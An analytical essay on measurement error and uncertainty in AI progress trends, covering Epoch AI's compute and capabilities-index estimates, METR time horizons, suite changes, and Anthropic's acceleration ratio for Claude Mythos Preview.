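Errors in compute estimates could distort a trend in several ways. Analysts now have to infer more of the figures than they used to, and if the newer methods tend to overestimate, the change of method will look like extra growth. Analysts who assume ordinary utilisation will also overestimate by more each year as developers do more reinforcement learning. Because Epoch AI derived Grok 4's figure from Grok 3's, an error in Grok 3's figure would move two of the largest and most recent points in the same direction.

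The usual test of a trend, multiplying each compute figure by a random factor as Sevilla and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal any of this. It shows only how independent errors, which matter least, affect the growth rate.

### Intervals and labels for growth rates

Epoch AI doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated the range of 4× to 6×, but it does explain the intervals for a similar trend, the growth of the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It took 500 resampled versions of the index, fitted a line to the record-setting models in each, and used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes as a 90% interval for the growth rate.

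A second interval, for the score of the next record-setting model, is wider because it also includes the scatter of individual models around the trend line. For mid-November 2026 it ran from 164 to 174, with a central value of 168. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the top of the interval. Progress may have sped up, but Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method since September, and about one model in twenty should score above the interval even if the trend is unchanged.

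Both intervals depend on the assumption that the trend is a straight line. They also don't account for an error that shifts newer models in the same direction in every resampled version of the data. If Epoch AI calculated the interval for compute in a similar way, that interval accounts for the scatter of the models around the line but not for such a shift.

When Epoch AI launched its dashboard, it said it would show confidence intervals and, separately, "labels representing our degree of uncertainty in the results". The dashboard no longer has these labels, but Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* preserves a copy from December 2025. The label was "Confident" for the growth of training compute, the ECI and chip performance per dollar, and "Likely" for the growth of the total stock of Nvidia chips and for algorithmic progress (the fall in the compute needed to reach a given accuracy).

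The model database uses the same words as the dashboard, but they can't mean the same thing for trends. A Confident compute figure is supposed to be within a factor of 3 of the true value. Applied to a growth rate of 5× a year, that would give a range of 1.7× to 15×, far wider than 4× to 6×. The dashboard labels make more sense as a judgement of the data and method behind a trend, like the IPCC's levels of confidence. "Likely" beside a narrow interval would then mean that the true rate could lie outside the interval because of problems with the data or method.

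That warning is appropriate for a possible drift, but the launch announcement doesn't give the criteria for either label. Readers therefore can't check the labels or work out how much to widen an interval. The dashboard, as updated on 5 November 2026, appears to have no labels or intervals beside its headline growth rates.

Longterm Wiki rates the dashboard's credibility 4 out of 5, a rating it says the page inherits from its publisher. Every trend on the page gets the same rating, including the two that Epoch AI considered less certain.

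### Missing compute figures

A trend can also be wrong when every figure in it is right, if the missing figures differ from the rest. Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain capabilities, found that the public record couldn't support one, and instead audited the record for 62 systems up to 12 August 2026.

| Public record | 27 closed systems | 35 open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
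| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

The 19 closed systems without a compute estimate include every closed release from 2026 in the sample. That leaves seven systems for estimating how time horizons grow with compute. These seven are clustered in time, and Costa warns that a line fitted to them can't show whether compute, better algorithms or something else caused the improvement.

The overlap depends partly on which measurements one accepts. Costa used METR's current task suite. Epoch AI's table lists 33 models with time horizons from METR's earlier suite, and 15 of them have a compute figure, including several from DeepSeek and Alibaba. So the lack of open-weight models partly results from METR's change of suite. The gap for closed models appears in both records, though. For 2025, Epoch AI's table has compute figures for all five open-weight models but only three of the 12 closed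 ones (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4).

Whether a compute figure is missing depends on the developer, the release date and whether the weights are public, all of which are related to how much compute the developer used. Analysts therefore can't ignore the gaps or fill them in from similar models, as they could if the gaps were random. Epoch AI explained in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that it gives priority to testing frontier models. As a result, compute figures are missing mostly for the largest models, while test scores are missing mostly for small ones.

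Undisclosed training runs can make growth look much slower than it is, even when every known figure is exact. Suppose the largest training run grows exactly 5× a year, from 1 unit to 5, 25, 125 and 625. In the last two years, the leading developers stop disclosing, and the largest known run is a tenth the size of the true largest. The public record is then 1, 5, 25, 12.5 and 62.5. A line fitted to those numbers shows growth of only 2.5× a year.

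Filling in missing compute values can cause errors in either direction. An analyst who assumes that closed models use as much compute as open-weight models from the same year will probably underestimate their compute. Assuming that they follow the earlier trend may overestimate it, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Inferring compute from test scores is circular if the aim is to compare compute with capability. It is safer to fit the trend twice, once with the lowest plausible values for the missing models and once with the highest. If both fits show rapid growth, the missing values don't affect that conclusion. If the fits disagree, no statistical method can settle the question without more disclosure.

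### When most of the measurements come from one group

Costa also counted the sources of the evidence on capability. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, mostly benchmark scores, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, apparently a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems. Only six of the 71 appeared in peer-reviewed publications.

Costa measured this concentration by squaring each source's share of the results and adding up the squares, which gives 0.542. If all the sources had equal shares, this sum would be one divided by the number of sources, so 0.542 corresponds to 1.85 equal sources, although the results come from 16.

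The 52 results are useful, but they don't confirm one another, because METR used the same tasks, human times and curve for all of them. If METR overestimated how long people take on the long tasks, it also overestimated the horizons of the best models. The best models are also the newest, so the error would make growth look faster than it is. More results from METR would not reveal this error, but results from another group with its own tasks could.

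The percentages describe Costa's sample and can't be generalised to the whole field. Costa chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned forecast, and lists four known systems that the audit leaves out. The 73% figure also depends on which benchmarks the audit includes. METR's share would be much lower if the audit included every score behind the ECI, which covers 59 benchmarks. The sample is less likely to explain why new closed models lack compute figures, since Epoch AI's table has the same pattern.

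### Joining two versions of a test

Long trends in capability usually have to cross from one version of a test to another. Costa compared the results of seven systems that METR had measured on both its first task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, and the January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, by fitting:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so growth rates stay the same. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling of the horizon on the old suite therefore corresponds to an increase by a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one, so the same models appear to progress faster.

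*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's first estimate was a doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3× a year, and that growth was about 10× a year after the update. Under Costa's link between the two suites, 10× on the new suite corresponds to about 6.7× on the old one, with a range of 5.2× to 9.5×. The change of suite might therefore explain part of the increase, but most of it would remain.

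The link is weak evidence. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single system is responsible for the result, but a comparison of seven systems could reliably detect a stretch only if it were about 25% or larger. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally make the slope too low, though the two suites share many tasks and therefore some of the same errors. The link also can't show which suite is more accurate.

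For tests scored in percentages, the slope can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on the exam MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the scale on which the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98, so the new exam seemed to preserve the size of the differences between models. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages.

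Epoch AI keeps refitting the ECI, so a trend in ECI scores should use scores from a single version. Epoch AI scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 140.5 in an analysis of data up to December 2025, and at 143.0 in September 2026. The difference equals about two months of progress at 14 points a year, so mixing old and new scores could make a trend look faster than it is.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

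Epoch AI used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 to test whether the pace of AI progress had changed. It fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that fitted best.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
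| Growth after the bend | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as one that can't. Epoch AI therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, AIC by 13.5 to 1 and BIC by 5.7 to 1. Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled sets of record-setting models, and AIC favoured the bend in about 90% of them and BIC in about 80%. This is fairly good evidence that the trend changed, though some of the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's interval in these data is 18 points wide, equivalent to more than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

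The date of the acceleration is more doubtful. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the date. This may be because Epoch AI required the two halves of the trend line to meet at the bend, so the fit couldn't include a sudden jump. Its September 2026 analysis has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other on the day o1-preview came out. The two lines cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that has to join them will therefore put the bend months too early, even if nothing changed until September 2024.

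The test also allowed only for sudden changes of speed. Epoch AI has acknowledged that real accelerations might be more gradual, and its first analysis didn't try a smooth curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the data up to some date, predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated. This is a stricter test than checking the fit to past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

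Epoch AI compared how well different trend shapes predicted four measures of capability. On three of them, the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast. The two-line shape had some advantage in the comparison because Epoch AI chose it after seeing what had happened. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

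The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, or because only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The evidence for acceleration is therefore stronger in those subjects than for AI capabilities in general.

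### The slope ratio for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran a similar test in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and safety that it published with the model. It built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then divided the slope after a chosen bend by the slope before it. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic put the bend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, gives the three results:

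| Bend placed at | Before (points a year) | After (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The choice hardly changes the slope before the bend, but it does change the slope of the short stretch after it. In the last row, that stretch depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6. If its score were 3 points too high, correcting it would lower the slope after the bend by about 18 points a year and the ratio from 4.3 to 3.1. An error of that size is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and Anthropic called its error bars "quite large".

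Those error bars may still be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap so much that they closely resemble each other. For a simple average of independent scores, this procedure gives an interval only half as wide as it should be, unless the analyst corrects for it. It also can't show how the results would change with benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't use, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

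Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out a speedup caused by AI. If progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up, but a speedup could have other causes. In this case, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and they attributed those gains to human research. Anthropic couldn't publish the details, so readers have to take its word for this evidence, and it has a stake in the answer.

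Later models give some indication of whether the bend was real. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months ahead of schedule, and Claude Opus 4.7 only 1 point above. On that evidence, Mythos Preview could have been a single jump. In November 2026, METR published a review based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the review's finding that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

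The review also shows how missing models can change a trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. When METR adds unreleased models, that reading no longer works, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders don't have those scores, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

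Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which is wider than the interval from the index alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline raises the ratio even if the recent pace is ordinary. Resampling would not reveal either problem, so METR was right to widen the range by judgement.

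### Whether progress is still speeding up

A trend can have sped up once and then stayed steady, or it can keep accelerating. The two possibilities look almost the same in the data so far, but they lead to very different forecasts. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results from METR's current suite. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means steady exponential growth, a quadratic means growth that keeps accelerating, a power law can bend either way, and the fourth curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts for when models will reach a 50% horizon of one month were:

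| Growth curve | Average forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reaches it | |

An analyst who published only the first row would report a 95% interval of 14 months, which excludes the average forecasts in the next two rows. The three intervals together span 26 months, not counting the curve that levels off. For a horizon of 125 years, the straight-line forecast is July 2032 and the quadratic forecast is December 2029. All these intervals are somewhat too narrow because the reanalysis treats METR's human times as exact.

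Kwa of METR replied that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period. The reanalyst then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer record has a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows closely, but the reanalyst didn't try a line with a bend.

The reanalysis doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding that time horizons began growing faster with reasoning models. Epoch AI compared data from before and after those models arrived, while most of the current suite's results come from after, when even a straight line gives a doubling time of only about 4.3 months. The reanalysis leaves open whether that pace is itself increasing. More models will help answer this only if METR's tests can measure them, because the curves differ most at long horizons, where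 METR has the fewest tasks.
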